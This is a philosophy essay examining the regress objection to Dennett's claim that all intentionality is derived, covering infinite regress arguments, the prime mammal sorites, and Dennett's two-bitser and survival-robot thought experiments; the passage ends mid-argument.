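# Derived Intentionality: The Regress Objection and Dennett's Appeal to Evolution

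## What it means for aboutness to be derived

Intentionality is the property of being about something. A belief can be about icebergs, but an iceberg isn't about anything. Dennett and Haugeland (1987) begin with examples of this sort in *Intentionality*, and their list of things with the property includes hopes, fears, perceptions, headlines, charts and computer programs. Speaks (2007) adds another example in *Intentionality*, the needle of a fuel gauge, which is about the amount of petrol in the tank. The word does not refer specifically to doing things on purpose. An intention to finish an article has intentionality because it is about a future action, but so does the fear of missing the deadline.

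The philosopher Daniel Dennett told Madigan, in *Minds & Machines*, that a map of Dublin is about the layout of the city's streets and that *War and Peace* is about, among other things, Napoleon in Russia. Most people would add that the map and the novel are about these things only because someone drew the one and wrote the other. Philosophers call this kind of aboutness derived intentionality, and they commonly contrast it with the aboutness of thoughts, which seems to need no outside source. Dennett denied this contrast. In his view, human thoughts have derived intentionality too, and its source is natural selection, a process without a mind. The worry is that derived aboutness must come from somewhere, so a world with no other kind would need an endless regress of sources. Several key words in this dispute have more than one sense, and the participants have often misunderstood one another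 as a result.

### Missing objects and mistakes

Ordinary relations need two existing things. Cleopatra can kiss Caesar only if he exists, but a person can love Anna Karenina, who never lived, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* points out. Children believe in Santa Claus, and people once believed in Poseidon. In one sense both groups believe in nothing, yet their states of mind differ from each other and from a sceptic's. Dennett and Haugeland reject the suggestion that such beliefs are about ideas in the believers' heads, which do at least exist. Everyone can agree that the idea of Poseidon exists without believing in Poseidon, and a person who wants a two-ton diamond already has the idea of one but still lacks the diamond. When the object does exist, as when someone believes that London is crowded, the belief is about the city and not about a mental picture of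 it.

Aboutness also depends on how a thinker picks out the object. Suppose Jones, unknown to his neighbours, is the Mad Strangler. Anyone who sits next to Jones sits next to the Mad Strangler, whatever anybody thinks. But a man who hopes Jones will marry his sister does not, in any ordinary sense, hope the Mad Strangler will marry her. Philosophers call what a thought, sentence or signal means or is about its *content*. The two hopes have different contents, although they concern the same man.

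Beliefs and sentences can misrepresent. A person can shout "fire" in a building where nothing is burning, for example. Many philosophers think a state represents something only if it could be wrong. Smoke does not meet this condition. A person who sees smoke can learn of the fire that produced it, but the smoke itself is never mistaken. The philosopher Fred Dretske held that one thing carries information about another when a law of nature connects the two. Where that connection fails, the first thing carries no information about the second, rather than false information.

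The reason for the test is that if a state were about whatever set it off, every occurrence of it would be correct, and "correct" would mean only "occurred". Any account of aboutness therefore has to explain what makes some occurrences mistakes. The test applies to kinds of state, not to individual thoughts. "I exist" is true whenever anyone thinks it, but its concepts also occur in thoughts that can be false. Desires need a parallel notion, because they can be unmet but not false.

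### What derivation is

The ink marks that spell "Napoleon was exiled to Elba" are about Napoleon, but nothing in the chemistry or shape of the ink connects them to him. Dennett and Haugeland explain the connection, as most philosophers would, by the role of the marks in a language whose speakers have beliefs about Napoleon and want to communicate them.

Oreffo (2019) defines this exactly in *Mentality as Nonderivative Intentionality*. A thing *x* has derived intentionality if and only if some other thing *y* represents something, and *y*'s doing so is at least part of what makes *x* represent. The words "at least part" allow for mixed cases. In a fuel gauge, the float and wiring make the needle follow the petrol level, but the designers' purposes help to explain why reading "empty" on a full tank counts as a fault. If those purposes are part of what makes the needle represent, its aboutness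 is derived, however much the float and wiring also contribute.

The word "makes" is stricter than "causes". A person's belief that there is a basket nearby may cause the person to drop litter into it without making the dropping a representation of a basket. Oreffo also excludes mere influence on content. A picture helps to determine what a viewer's visual experience is of, but the experience would be of something even if the picture represented nothing. Jafarov (2019), in *Intentionality and Perception*, distinguishes two further senses of "derived", one in which organisms get their traits from genes through evolution and another in which sentences get their meanings because people assign them. Biological descent counts as derivation under Oreffo's definition only if the ancestor, the genes or the evolutionary process has aboutness of its own to contribute.

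Dennett and Haugeland illustrate derived aboutness with an encyclopedia. It holds information about thousands of things, but only as a device that people designed for their own use. If someone loaded its text into a computer and turned the index into a question-answering system, a naive user might think a person was answering. The system would still be a tool, and its only goal, to answer correctly, would come from its makers. A chess computer has less servile goals: to beat its human opponent, to conceal what it "knows", and perhaps to trick the opponent. Some of its internal states represent the current position, and some of its processes explore possible continuations. Most people will still say that all this aboutness comes from the builders.

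Dennett and Haugeland call the theme persuasive but say it is not really an argument. That seems right, because the chess machine example makes it plausible that a machine can converse and have goals while its intentionality is still derived, but leaves open whether the builders' purposes help make the machine's states about the board or only explain why the machine exists. On the second view, a state is about the black queen because of the way it tracks the queen and guides the next move, and the same would be true of an identical machine that came together by accident. Dennett and Haugeland use the example to ask why the human brain should be exempt. A shopping list on paper has derived intentionality, and they hold that whatever stores the same list in a shopper's memory has exactly the same status.

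The distinction arose from a problem with a claim by Franz Brentano, who revived a medieval term in 1874 and argued that all and only mental phenomena are directed at objects in this way. Words and maps seem to be counterexamples, since they are about things but are not mental. In the early 1980s John Haugeland, John Searle and others held that such things do have intentionality, but derive it from the people who use them. Speaks describes how this saves half of Brentano's thesis, because only mental things have *original* intentionality even if many other things have intentionality too.

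### Original, intrinsic, determinate and as-if

Searle distinguished three uses of intentional language with three example sentences, which Jafarov sets out. "I am thirsty", when true, reports a real desire for water. "My lawn is thirsty" reports no desire and is a figure of speech for the lawn's capacity to absorb water. The third sentence gives the meaning of the French words "j'ai grand soif", which is real but belongs to the words only because French speakers use them that way. Searle called the three cases intrinsic, as-if and derived. The lawn has no aboutness at all, so as-if intentionality is a convenient way of talking rather than a weak form of aboutness.

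Searle's first label covers two claims, and one can be true without the other. Original intentionality is aboutness that does not come from the aboutness of anything else. Neander notes in *Why I’m Not a Content Pragmatist* that it may be a basic feature of the universe, or it may arise from natural facts that involve no aboutness, such as causes, brain structure or history. Most recent philosophers have preferred the second view. Speaks quotes the philosopher Jerry Fodor: "If aboutness is real, it must really be something else." A natural explanation of thought therefore shows that thought is derived only if the explanation includes some further thing with aboutness.

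Calling intentionality intrinsic is a stronger claim than calling it original, because a thing would have intrinsic intentionality whatever its history, surroundings or interpreters. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Donald Davidson, an atom-for-atom duplicate of a living person forms by chance in a swamp. If human aboutness is intrinsic, the duplicate has thoughts about the world from its first moment, and Oreffo finds it intuitive that it does. A philosopher who explains content by evolutionary history has to disagree, because the duplicate has no ancestors, but can still hold that ordinary human thoughts have original intentionality, as long as nothing in that history had aboutness first. Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, asks whether original and intrinsic intentionality are the same. He uses "original" for both through most of the essay, and only near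 the end does he isolate the thinner sense, "derived from no other, ulterior source". An argument against intrinsic intentionality may therefore not count against original intentionality.

A separate demand is that content be determinate, meaning that some fact settles which of several candidate contents is the right one. Neander uses the example of toads, which snap at smallish, elongated things that move lengthwise, as worms do. A layer of cells in the visual part of the toad's brain fires rapidly when such a thing passes. The firing might represent prey, food, or simply something worm-like. If an experimenter slides a strip of cardboard lengthwise past the toad, the cells also fire. The toad has made an error if the firing represents food, but not if it represents something worm-like.

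Determinacy and derivation appear to be independent. Oreffo describes a person who stipulates that a symbol means that tomorrow is Thursday. For that person, the symbol's meaning is wholly derived, yet just as definite as the thought behind it. Conversely, the toad's brain state might have aboutness that isn't derived from any other and still have no single content. Dennett tends to conflate the two, as when he writes that the intentionality of a product of natural selection is "derivative and hence potentially indeterminate". That inference needs the further premise that natural selection leaves some questions of content open.

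### Stances, selection and function

Dennett described three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. The physical stance relies on the thing's material makeup and the laws of physics. The design stance relies on what the thing is designed to do. Anyone who sets a washing machine for forty minutes can predict when it will stop without knowing anything about its circuits. The intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Someone playing against a chess computer expects strong moves because they assume it wants to win and knows where the pieces are.

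A person can take the intentional stance even towards furniture. Dennett imagined a lectern that believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wishes above all to stay there. The physical stance already predicts that the lectern will not move, so talk of belief adds nothing, but the physical and design stances give little practical help with people, animals and chess computers. Searle objected that without a distinction between real and as-if intentionality, everything in the universe becomes mental. Jafarov, who otherwise sides with Searle, thinks Dennett's lectern example is an adequate reply. Philosophers disagree about what the stance describes when it works. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dennett is an instrumentalist, for whom talk of belief predicts behaviour but describes nothing real. That label fits his 1988 essay poorly, since he says there that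 "we may call our own intentionality real" provided that we recognise where it came from.

Charles Darwin used natural selection to explain how species change and why organisms suit their surroundings. Individuals in a population differ, and their offspring inherit some of the differences. Some inherited differences affect how many offspring an individual leaves. Variants that leave more offspring become more common, and over many generations the small changes can add up to an eye or a wing. No agent chooses the variants. Dennett insists that the process has no foresight and contains no representation of its results, although he often writes of "Mother Nature" and what she "had in mind".

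We can also use natural selection to say what an organ is for. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise. Animals whose hearts pumped well left more descendants, and the noise was a by-product, so philosophers say that there was selection *for* pumping and not for the noise. Ruth Millikan uses the term *proper function* for what an item's predecessors did that led to more items of the same kind being made. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, so it can fail, whereas a stone has no function to fail at. Corkscrews also have functions, but they get them from people who wanted to open bottles, while the heart got its function without anyone intending it.

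Teleosemantics, the family of theories to which Millikan's belongs, explains content by biological function. This appeals to people seeking a natural basis for error because functions provide a standard of success that no mind laid down. Millikan claims that aboutness requires a function, because a device can misrepresent only if it can malfunction. She does not claim that a function is enough, since a heart has one and is about nothing. Tyler Burge, a philosopher of mind and language, attacked this step in 2010. He argued that an organ's malfunction is a practical failure, which is distinct from a false belief's failure to be accurate. For example, an animal that takes every rustle in the grass for a predator will usually be wrong but may live longer as a result.

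## Stating the regress and testing whether it is valid

If the thoughts of the person who drew the map of Dublin are about the city because of some earlier thing with aboutness, the earlier thing needs a source too, and the question repeats. Critics of Dennett conclude that aboutness cannot all be second-hand. Their objection runs as follows:

1. Some things have intentionality.
2. If a thing has derived intentionality, the intentionality of some other thing is at least part of what gives it its own.
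3. So if all intentionality were derived, anyone who traced the sources backwards would either meet new ones for ever or come round to one already met.
4. The series of sources does not run on for ever.
5. The series does not come round in a circle.
6. Therefore something has original intentionality.

The argument is valid. Suppose that all intentionality is derived. Step 1 gives a starting point, such as a street sign. By step 2, the sign's intentionality comes from a source that also has intentionality. Since that intentionality is derived too, it needs a source of its own, and so on. The series of sources must then be endless or circular, but steps 4 and 5 rule out both. So some intentionality is not derived, which makes it original by definition.

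The argument works only if "derived" keeps the same meaning throughout. Step 2 is true by definition in Oreffo's sense, but false in the looser sense in which organisms derive their traits from evolution. In that sense, a trait can come from something that lacks it, as a giraffe's long neck comes from natural selection. Someone who says that all aboutness is derived in the looser sense faces no regress, but hasn't denied that original intentionality exists. Much of Dennett's reply depends on which sense he means.

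Step 1 is hard to give up. A philosopher can reject it by treating all talk of aboutness as a figure of speech, but then the map is not literally about Dublin. The remaining options are the endless series and the circle.

### When an endless series is a problem

Wieland (2013), in *Infinite Regress Arguments*, says a regress can be used either to refute a universal claim or to show that a proposed solution never solves its problem. The six steps use a regress in the first way, to refute the claim that all aboutness is derived. A critic might instead use it in the second way, and complain that "it got its aboutness from something else" never explains how anything comes to be about anything. That complaint could be fair even if an endless series were possible.

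Some endless series are harmless, such as the natural numbers, each of which has a successor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* illustrates the troubling kind with borrowed sugar. Anne borrows a bag from Breanna, who borrowed it from Craig, who borrowed it from Devi. If the chain of lenders ends, Anne's sugar came from the last lender, who is now a bag short. If the chain never ends, Anne has a bag of sugar even though no lender is short of one. Leibniz reasoned similarly about composite objects. He thought that if each got its reality from its parts, and the parts were composite too, nothing would have any reality. The contemporary philosopher Jonathan Schaffer agrees that in such a series being would be "infinitely deferred, never achieved".

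Ricki Bliss disagrees. Each person in the endless row got sugar from the next one, which explains how each came to have it, but leaves open why there is any sugar in the row. Graham Priest makes the same point with an endless series of objects, each of which becomes active only if the one before it is active. Either all of them are active or none is, and both are logically possible. If all are active, the state of each has an explanation, but nothing within the series explains why they are not all passive.

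On Bliss's view, whether a regress is vicious depends on what we wanted to explain. Dennett's 1988 essay is largely about "whence came our own intentionality", and an earlier source would answer that question. But if we want to know how a world of atoms comes to contain aboutness at all, the regress is vicious, because every answer assumes what needs explaining. An original source may not help either. If we have to accept its aboutness as a brute fact, we still don't know why there is any. An original source answers the wider question only if something other than aboutness explains the source's aboutness.

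A defender of endless series might try a different reply, that not every series is transmissive. Bob Hale called an explanation *transmissive* when the source's having a property is part of why the next thing has it. Peter Klein holds that every justified belief needs a reason, which needs a further reason, without end. He denies that this is vicious, because one proposition might be a reason for another simply by making it more probable. The further reasons must exist, but they don't transmit justification. This reply doesn't work for derived intentionality, because step 2 makes its series transmissive. A cartographer's line of ancestors, by contrast, is not transmissive. Her grandmother had thoughts, and without the grandmother there would be no map, but those thoughts do not help to make the map about Dublin.

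None of this proves that an endless series of sources is impossible. Ross Cameron, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, argues that an endless series of dependent things might leave their existence unexplained and still be real. He has also argued that, other things being equal, we should prefer a theory with a foundation because it gives one unified explanation instead of infinitely many separate ones. This is a reason to think that our world has a foundation, but it allows that another world might not. O'Conaill and Pearson (2023) observe that philosophers who rely on vicious regresses often simply assert that the regresses are vicious. If only the sugar analogy supported step 4, the objection would show that aboutness is unexplained unless it has an original source, but not that it has one.

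### Why this series is finite

Step 4 has better support from ordinary facts about time. Derivation through design is historical, because the designer must have the relevant thoughts before they can shape the product. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the parallel claim that every event has an earlier cause. We have good evidence that time began a finite time ago with the Big Bang, so an endless series of causes would have to fit into a finite period. That is mathematically possible if the gaps between events shrink fast enough. For example, if one event occurred a minute before the last, another half a minute before that, and so on, with each gap half the length of the previous one, the whole series would fit into two minutes.

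Acts of design cannot bunch together like this, because they take time. A nerve impulse lasts roughly a thousandth of a second. Life on Earth began around four billion years ago, which leaves room for only a finite number of steps of that length, about 10²⁰. Natural selection is much slower, since each round takes at least a generation.

Meaning can also derive from present sources rather than past ones. The word "Dublin" in a sentence written this morning gets its meaning from how people use it now. But only finitely many people and other organisms are alive at any time, so a series of sources among them must end or repeat. Someone could still propose an endless hierarchy of designers outside the universe, but no party to this dispute does.

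These facts support step 4 without settling whether every kind of dependence has a foundation. Leuenberger (2023), in *Circular Paths and Infinite Descent*, notes that one relation might have a foundation while another lacks one. For instance, matter might divide into ever smaller parts without end while aboutness still has a foundation.

### Circles

Historical derivation cannot go in a circle either, because nothing comes both before and after its own source. Circles are harder to rule out when the sources operate at the same time. Suppose Ana's words mean what they do because of what Ben means by his, Ben's mean what they do because of what Ana means by hers, and neither contributes anything else. Bliss (2014), in *Viciousness and Circles of Ground*, questions the near-unanimous assumption that such circles are impossible. Even if they are possible, this one has the same gap as Priest's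 endless series, because we can say why each person's words mean something given that the other's do, but not why either person's words mean anything at all.

The case changes if each neighbour also makes some sugar. Ana and Ben have both seen dogs and learned to respond to them, so each may contribute something to the meaning of "dog" that did not come from the other. Partly derived aboutness still counts as derived, so all the aboutness in their circle could be derived without any mystery about where it came from, and step 5 would then be false. This is a gap in the objection as it stands. A more careful conclusion would be that facts other than aboutness must contribute somewhere, whether to one thing or to several things together.

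Laurence BonJour's theory of justified belief offers a model for the second arrangement. He holds that justification belongs first to a whole system of beliefs, because of how its members fit together, and to each belief only as a member. A philosopher who said the same of aboutness would be placing original intentionality in a whole mind or a community of speakers. A ring of interpreters would not work if they had beliefs only because they treated one another as having them. *Two Improvements to the Intentional Stance Theory* makes the related point that explaining the intentional stance by the interpreter's own beliefs would be viciously circular.

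### What the conclusion leaves open

Even when the argument succeeds, it shows less than people often think. Suppose a match lights the first candle in a row, and each candle lights the next. The match did not take its flame from another flame, so its flame is original in the relevant sense. That flame is still easy to explain, since friction set off the chemicals in the match head. It is not intrinsic either, because the match would go out in a jar without oxygen. Someone could also have lit a second row with a second match.

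The objection does not establish that the original source of aboutness is a human mind. The cartographer's thoughts end the series only if no earlier aboutness helps to make them about Dublin, and Dennett disputes that. He mocks the opposing view, on which "we are Unmeant Meaners", by comparing us to Aristotle's God, the Unmoved Mover. But one can deny that human beings have a privileged position and still accept step 6, because the first Unmeant Meaner might have been another animal, such as a fish.

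The conclusion also allows many original sources. Aristotle argued that if we wanted everything for the sake of something else, "all desire would be futile and vain", and he inferred that there is a highest good. But the regress shows only that people want something for its own sake. They might want several things that way, such as friendship and knowledge, and showing that everything aims at one good takes a further argument. Similarly, every series of sources could end without all of them ending in the same place. Cameron adds in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaphysical Foundationalism and the Well-Foundedness of Grounding* that infinitely many things could each depend on the next while all of them also depended on one fundamental thing. So even an endless series of derived cases would be compatible with an original source on which they all depend.

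The six steps do not require the original aboutness to be determinate, so the first state with any aboutness might have had no single content. A source also need not be about the same things as what derives from it. The engineers who designed a kitchen thermometer never thought about the temperature in one particular kitchen last Tuesday, but the thermometer represented it. Later aboutness can be more specific than its source, so the crudeness of an early organism's states does not rule them out as the original source.

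### The prime mammal

Any talk of an original source suggests that there was a first case, perhaps an animal with thoughts whose parents had none. Dennett has a well-known reply to demands for a first case, adapted from the philosopher David Sanford. The blogger Pollack quotes the version in *Freedom Evolves*. Its premises are that every mammal has a mammal for a mother and that, if there have been any mammals, there have been only finitely many. But a single mammal would need a mammal mother, who would need one too, and so on without end. It would follow that there have never been any mammals.

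Sanford (1975), in *Infinity and vagueness*, analysed the general pattern. Take a relation R, which here can be "is a mammal and an ancestor of". The following five statements cannot all be true:

- Something has R to something. (Some mammal is an ancestor.)
- R is asymmetric. (No two animals are each other's ancestors.)
- R is transitive. (An ancestor's mammal ancestor is also one's own.)
- Whatever has R to something has something that bears R to it. (Every mammal with descendants has a mammal ancestor.)
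- R relates only finitely many things.

The fourth statement must be rejected, although nobody can produce a clear exception to it. According to Sanford, when a concept is vague, a general statement of this form can fail to be true without having a clear counterexample. A finite series can then lack a definite first member. He even considers whether there might have been finitely many hours without a first hour.

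Mammals fit this description well. A mother and her offspring differ so little that it would be absurd to call one a reptile and the other a mammal, but small differences add up. Some fossil animals from about 200 million years ago had both the old reptilian jaw joint and the new mammalian one. The sorites, or heap, paradox has the same structure. Taking one grain from a heap never seems to destroy it, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* shows how repeating that step leads to the conclusion that a single grain is a heap.

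Dennett had used the mammal argument against the Consequence Argument, a standard argument that determinism would leave us unable to do otherwise than we do. Gustafsson (2023) replied that the comparison fails because the mammal argument is unconvincing as a sorites, and the Consequence Argument is not a sorites. The regress objection is not one either, since it has no premise that small differences can never matter. Step 2 is a definition, and "all intentionality is derived" is the claim under attack. If anything, the comparison favours Dennett's critics. The sensible response to the mammal argument is to give up the claim that every mammal had a mammal mother, and the counterpart of that claim is that all aboutness has a source with aboutness.

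The example does remove one reason for resisting the conclusion. Philosophers disagree about how to describe vague boundaries. Some think there was a first mammal that nobody could identify. Others think it is true that some mammal came first, but not true of any particular animal that it was first. A third group thinks neither answer is strictly true. But nobody concludes that mammals have always existed. Likewise, our inability to name the first thing with aboutness is no evidence that all aboutness is derived.

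Pollack goes further and says that insisting on a boundary in the history of intentionality is the same error as insisting on a first mammal. That doesn't follow, because a gradual process can have a sudden result. A pond cools gradually but begins to freeze at a definite temperature. If aboutness requires consciousness, and consciousness is either present or absent, then there was a first case. If aboutness consists of several abilities that can each be weaker or stronger, we should expect borderline cases. A bacterium that swims towards sugar responds to something useful in its surroundings. A toad does this with a greater range of responses, and a person can also think about sugar that isn't there, or wonder whether the white powder is salt. It is hard to see why aboutness should begin at exactly one point in that progression.

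Aboutness can begin gradually, as mammals did, only if it is made up of features that are not themselves aboutness. An animal is a mammal because of features such as hair, milk and the structure of its jaw, and its ancestors could acquire these one at a time without already being mammals. If instead each generation's faint aboutness existed only because of still fainter aboutness in the generation before, the faintest aboutness in a finite lineage would still need some other explanation. A gradual origin is therefore a way for original intentionality to arise from natural facts, and it does not support the claim that all intentionality is derived.

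### Where the series could end

To stop the regress, a candidate must really be about something and must not owe this wholly or partly to the aboutness of anything else. It must also help to explain the aboutness of later things, such as maps. Philosophers have proposed, or their arguments suggest, quite different candidates:

- **Human thought.** Searle and Fodor contrast it with the derived intentionality of artifacts.
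- **Mental states in general.** Oreffo argues that all and only mental states have underived intentionality, and rejects a narrower view that limits it to conscious states.
- **States shaped by learning.** Dretske told Dennett that an artifact could acquire original intentionality, but could not have it at the moment of its creation.
- **Causal connections between thoughts and things.** Fodor tries to explain what a mental symbol means by the way its causes depend on one another, without any appeal to evolutionary purposes.
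- **States with biological functions.** On Millikan's approach, the first aboutness could belong to an organism whose states have such functions.
- **Genes.** Dennett considers them as the source because Richard Dawkins described organisms as machines for the survival of genes, though he admits that their "selfishness" looks like a clear case of as-if intentionality.
- **Natural selection itself.** This is where Dennett ends the series, although he says the process contains no representation.
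- **A community of interpreters.** Its members would have aboutness together, through their dealings with one another, and no single member would have it first.

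## Dennett's case that people are artifacts of natural selection

Dennett's reason for refusing to end the series at human thought goes back, by Dennett's account, to a conversation in the autumn of 1985. He and several other philosophers were discussing a draft chapter by Jerry Fodor on how a state can misrepresent. Dennett suggested starting with a very simple case, in which a vending machine's coin-tester accepts a slug, a piece of metal that passes for a coin. Fodor replied at once that the case was irrelevant, because "John Searle is right about one thing; he's right about artifacts like that." Fodor said that such artifacts have only derived intentionality.

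Dennett had been arguing with Searle for years and had assumed that Fodor was on his side. He came to think that several disputes about meaning and error rested on a disagreement about artifacts. In 1986 he circulated a deliberately oversimplified draft that sorted philosophers into good guys and bad guys, and many of those he attacked replied in detail. The finished essay, "Evolution, Error and Intentionality", also became the eighth chapter of his 1987 book *The Intentional Stance*. Its two main thought experiments concern a machine far too simple to think and a robot that could probably pass for a thinker.

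### The vending machine in Panama

The simple machine is a soft-drink dispenser with a device that accepts American quarters. Dennett calls the device a "two-bitser", after the slang for 25 cents. When someone inserts a quarter, the device normally goes into a physical state, Q, which we might describe as meaning "U.S. quarter here now". Some slugs also put it into state Q, and some good quarters don't. The owners could install a better device, but forgers could then make better slugs, and eventually each improvement would cost more than the fraud it prevented.

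Suppose slugs of a certain kind, K, always put the device into state Q. The laws of physics then connect K-slugs with Q just as firmly as they connect quarters with Q. Physics gives us no reason to say that the device detects quarters and is wrong about K-slugs, rather than that it detects quarters-or-K-slugs and is right about both. According to Dennett, only the shared intentions of the people who design, build, own and use the device make it a detector of quarters. Dennett and Haugeland use the same example in their encyclopedia entry and call it a textbook case of derived intentionality.

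Now someone ships the machine to Panama. The Panamanian quarter-balboa has its own design and lettering, but those minted between 1966 and 1984 have the same weight, thickness, diameter and metal as a U.S. quarter, because American mints struck them from the same stock. The machine therefore accepts them. Nothing inside it has changed, but its new owners want quarter-balboas, so a U.S. quarter now counts as a slug. Dennett uses the label QB for the state when it means "Panamanian quarter-balboa here now".

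Dennett agrees with Millikan that when Q becomes QB depends on selection. If the holder of the Panamanian Pepsi-Cola franchise chose the machine because it could detect quarter-balboas, it is right the first time it accepts one, even if its counter still shows 1,435,792 American transactions. If the machine reached Panama by accident, its first acceptance of a quarter-balboa means nothing. Its later acceptances count as QB once somebody notices that the machine is useful and puts it to work.

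The example makes it plausible that what a state means can depend on things outside it. It also suggests that some questions about meaning have no answer. If a machine's use changes gradually, there may be a period when no fact determines which coin it is detecting.

Near the end of the essay, Dennett weakens his own rule about selection. Someone might try to make a pocket watch and produce a useless watch that is a superb paperweight. He thinks the maker's intention doesn't settle what the object is for, and neither does the franchise holder's choice, since the franchise holder "may be a fool". He says we get more reliable answers by looking at what a thing does well than at its history. If that is right, it is less clear that the coin-tester, the textbook case of derived intentionality, owes its meaning to its owner's thoughts.

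### Horses and schmorses

Fodor and Searle could accept Dennett's verdict on the vending machine, because they think talk of its "perceptions" is only a manner of speaking. The dispute begins when Dennett applies the same rules to people. In Dennett's example, a man called Jones looks out of a window and believes he sees a horse. He is then moved to Twin Earth, an imaginary planet that the philosopher Hilary Putnam made famous. Dennett's version of the planet has schmorses instead of horses. Only a trained biologist with special equipment could tell the two apart, and the inhabitants call schmorses "horses". The question is whether Jones, when he sees a schmorse, wrongly believes that it is a horse or rightly believes that it is a schmorse.

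Dennett says that people believe in original intentionality if they feel sure there is a fact about which belief Jones has. He puts Fodor, Searle, Dretske, Burge and Saul Kripke in this camp, along with Roderick Chisholm, Thomas Nagel, Karl Popper and John Eccles. In his own camp he puts Millikan, Davidson, Haugeland, Quine, Sellars, Richard Rorty, Robert Stalnaker, the Churchlands and almost everyone working in artificial intelligence. He later connected the division with attitudes to Darwin, writing in 1995 that hostility to artificial intelligence and Darwinism lay beneath much influential philosophy of the period. Language Log's *Artificial Intelligence and its evil twin, Darwinism* takes its title from that sentence.

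Dennett's question about Jones is a poor way to sort philosophers, because it tests their views on whether content is determinate, not on whether it is derived. Millikan is in Dennett's camp, but she argues in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind* (2021) that most of what people think has definite content within fairly narrow limits. Jonathan Bennett, who also counted himself an ally, does not fit Dennett's scheme either. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993), he agrees that what an animal believes depends on its relations to its surroundings, but he is not convinced that its beliefs derive from the purposes of anything else.

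The parallel between Jones and the vending machine is also loose. Bennett points out that the franchise holder's wishes have nothing to do with the machine's origins, whereas natural selection does have to do with an animal's. Nobody on Twin Earth has selected Jones for his ability to spot schmorses, so he is more like the machine that reaches Panama by accident. A better parallel is a population of animals whose descendants spend thousands of generations in a new environment. The panda's "thumb", for example, began as a wrist bone. A brain state's function might change in the same way, but not during Jones's visit.

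### The robot that carries a sleeper

In the second thought experiment, a person wants to experience the twenty-fifth century and can only do so by hibernating in a capsule until 2401. The capsule needs energy and protection for more than four hundred years, and the sleeper can't rely on distant descendants to look after it. One option is to build a fixed installation in a place with plenty of water and sunlight, but it couldn't move if somebody decided to build a motorway through the site. The other is to put the capsule inside a giant mobile robot. Dennett notes that these strategies correspond roughly to plants and animals.

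The sleeper chooses the robot. It will have to find energy, avoid danger and make new plans without help from its unconscious passenger. Other people may have had the same idea, so it must also be able to compete with other robots for supplies and judge when to cooperate with them. To keep the project manageable, the sleeper makes it only as good at telling things apart as it will probably need to be.

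Such a robot would set itself goals that its designer never thought of. Some might take a century, and some might be bad for the sleeper. Another robot might persuade it to abandon its mission. It would need to monitor its internal states, and it could tell people what it took them to mean. Dennett thinks it would probably do well in a Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. Yet anyone who agrees with Fodor about artifacts has to say that the robot has no original intentionality, because its states are about things only in virtue of the job its maker gave it.

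Dennett then points out that his story closely matches Dawkins's account of living things as survival machines. Genes cannot act quickly or intelligently to preserve themselves, but they have lasted because they help build bodies that can. Bodies with clever brains may pursue goals that do not help the genes, as when someone decides not to have children. If the robot has only derived intentionality, Dennett says, then so do we, and "our intentionality is exactly like that of the robot".

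The analogy is imperfect because the sleeper both designs the robot and benefits from it, while genes benefit from the design of bodies but don't design anything. Dennett says that genes "could not be more stupid". He therefore traces our intentionality first to genes and then, when he asks who did the designing, to natural selection. He also admits that the robot's engineers used foresight and natural selection does not.

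In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) wrote that he had been dumbfounded when philosophers dismissed the survival-machine idea, because the biology behind it wasn't controversial. Biologists do accept that our bodies come from a process that tracks the "interests" of genes. But the argument depends on the philosophical claim that a thought about Paris gets its aboutness from the same process, and one can accept the biology without accepting that claim.

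### The argument and two ways out

The robot story gives Dennett an argument with two premises:

1. No artifact has original intentionality.
2. Human beings are artifacts, because natural selection designed them.
3. Therefore human beings do not have original intentionality.

The argument is valid, but Dennett takes the first premise from his opponents and doesn't try to prove it independently. He says that the conclusion follows "if we cling to this view" of artifacts. The argument is therefore a challenge to people like Fodor, who accept the first premise but reject the conclusion. They can avoid the conclusion by rejecting either premise.

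Someone who rejects the first premise allows that an artifact could have original intentionality. The vending machine example is weak evidence against this, because the machine is so simple. Bennett proposes that we should credit a creature with beliefs and desires only if doing so lets us group behaviour that we could not otherwise group. Suppose an animal waves its tentacles towards its mouth whenever it meets a certain chemical. A single mechanism explains this, so mentioning beliefs adds nothing to the explanation. Another animal runs, climbs, swims or digs, depending on which smells and sounds it meets, and usually ends up with food. Its movements have little in common except that they tend to get it food, which gives us a reason to say that it wants food and has beliefs about where to find it.

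By this standard, Bennett argues, we can say that the vending machine never makes mistakes, because it never has beliefs, without having to say the same of complicated animals. We can often recognise an animal's mistakes by comparing different parts of its behaviour, as people did for centuries without having heard of evolution. If an animal catches flies in many ways and ignores bark whenever it has a good look at it, it has probably made a mistake when it snaps at a scrap of bark blowing past.

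The sleeper's robot would easily meet Bennett's condition. Its interactions with the world might explain what its states are about, even though the sleeper's purposes explain why anyone built it. Dretske defended a different version of this reply, which requires the robot to learn first.

Dennett (1993), in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, replied that he had picked a "dead-simple" machine on purpose, so that everyone would agree about it. His opponents would then have to say which feature of a more complicated case brings in new principles. He also doubted that Bennett's condition draws a firm line, since a behaviour that one theorist groups under "getting food" may look to another like a long list of separate reflexes. This is a fair objection to anyone who thinks complexity always gives a state one definite content. It is weaker as a defence of the first premise, because the robot's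 states might have somewhat indefinite content without getting it from the sleeper.

The other reply is to deny that products of natural selection are artifacts in the relevant sense. People find the first premise plausible because they think of objects like maps, which get their meaning partly from their makers' thoughts. By Dennett's own account, natural selection represents nothing. If "artifact" means something made by a thinking designer, the second premise is false. If it means the product of any process that yields good designs, the second premise may be true, but the usual reason for believing the first premise no longer applies to every artifact.

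Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, argues that even if natural selection helps to explain why people have thoughts, it doesn't follow that the thoughts have derived intentionality. For example, his shirt is white partly because he didn't drip coffee on it that morning, but nobody would say that its colour derives from his being careful. Nanay adds that philosophers of biology disagree about whether selection explains why an individual has a trait, or only why the trait is common in a population.

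He also argues that natural selection cannot give things functions as a designer can. When someone designs a corkscrew to open bottles, that fact is enough to explain why the corkscrew has that function. Selection, however, acted on the hearts of a person's ancestors. To pass their function on to the person's own heart, we have to treat all these hearts as things of one type. Nanay thinks there is no good way to do this:

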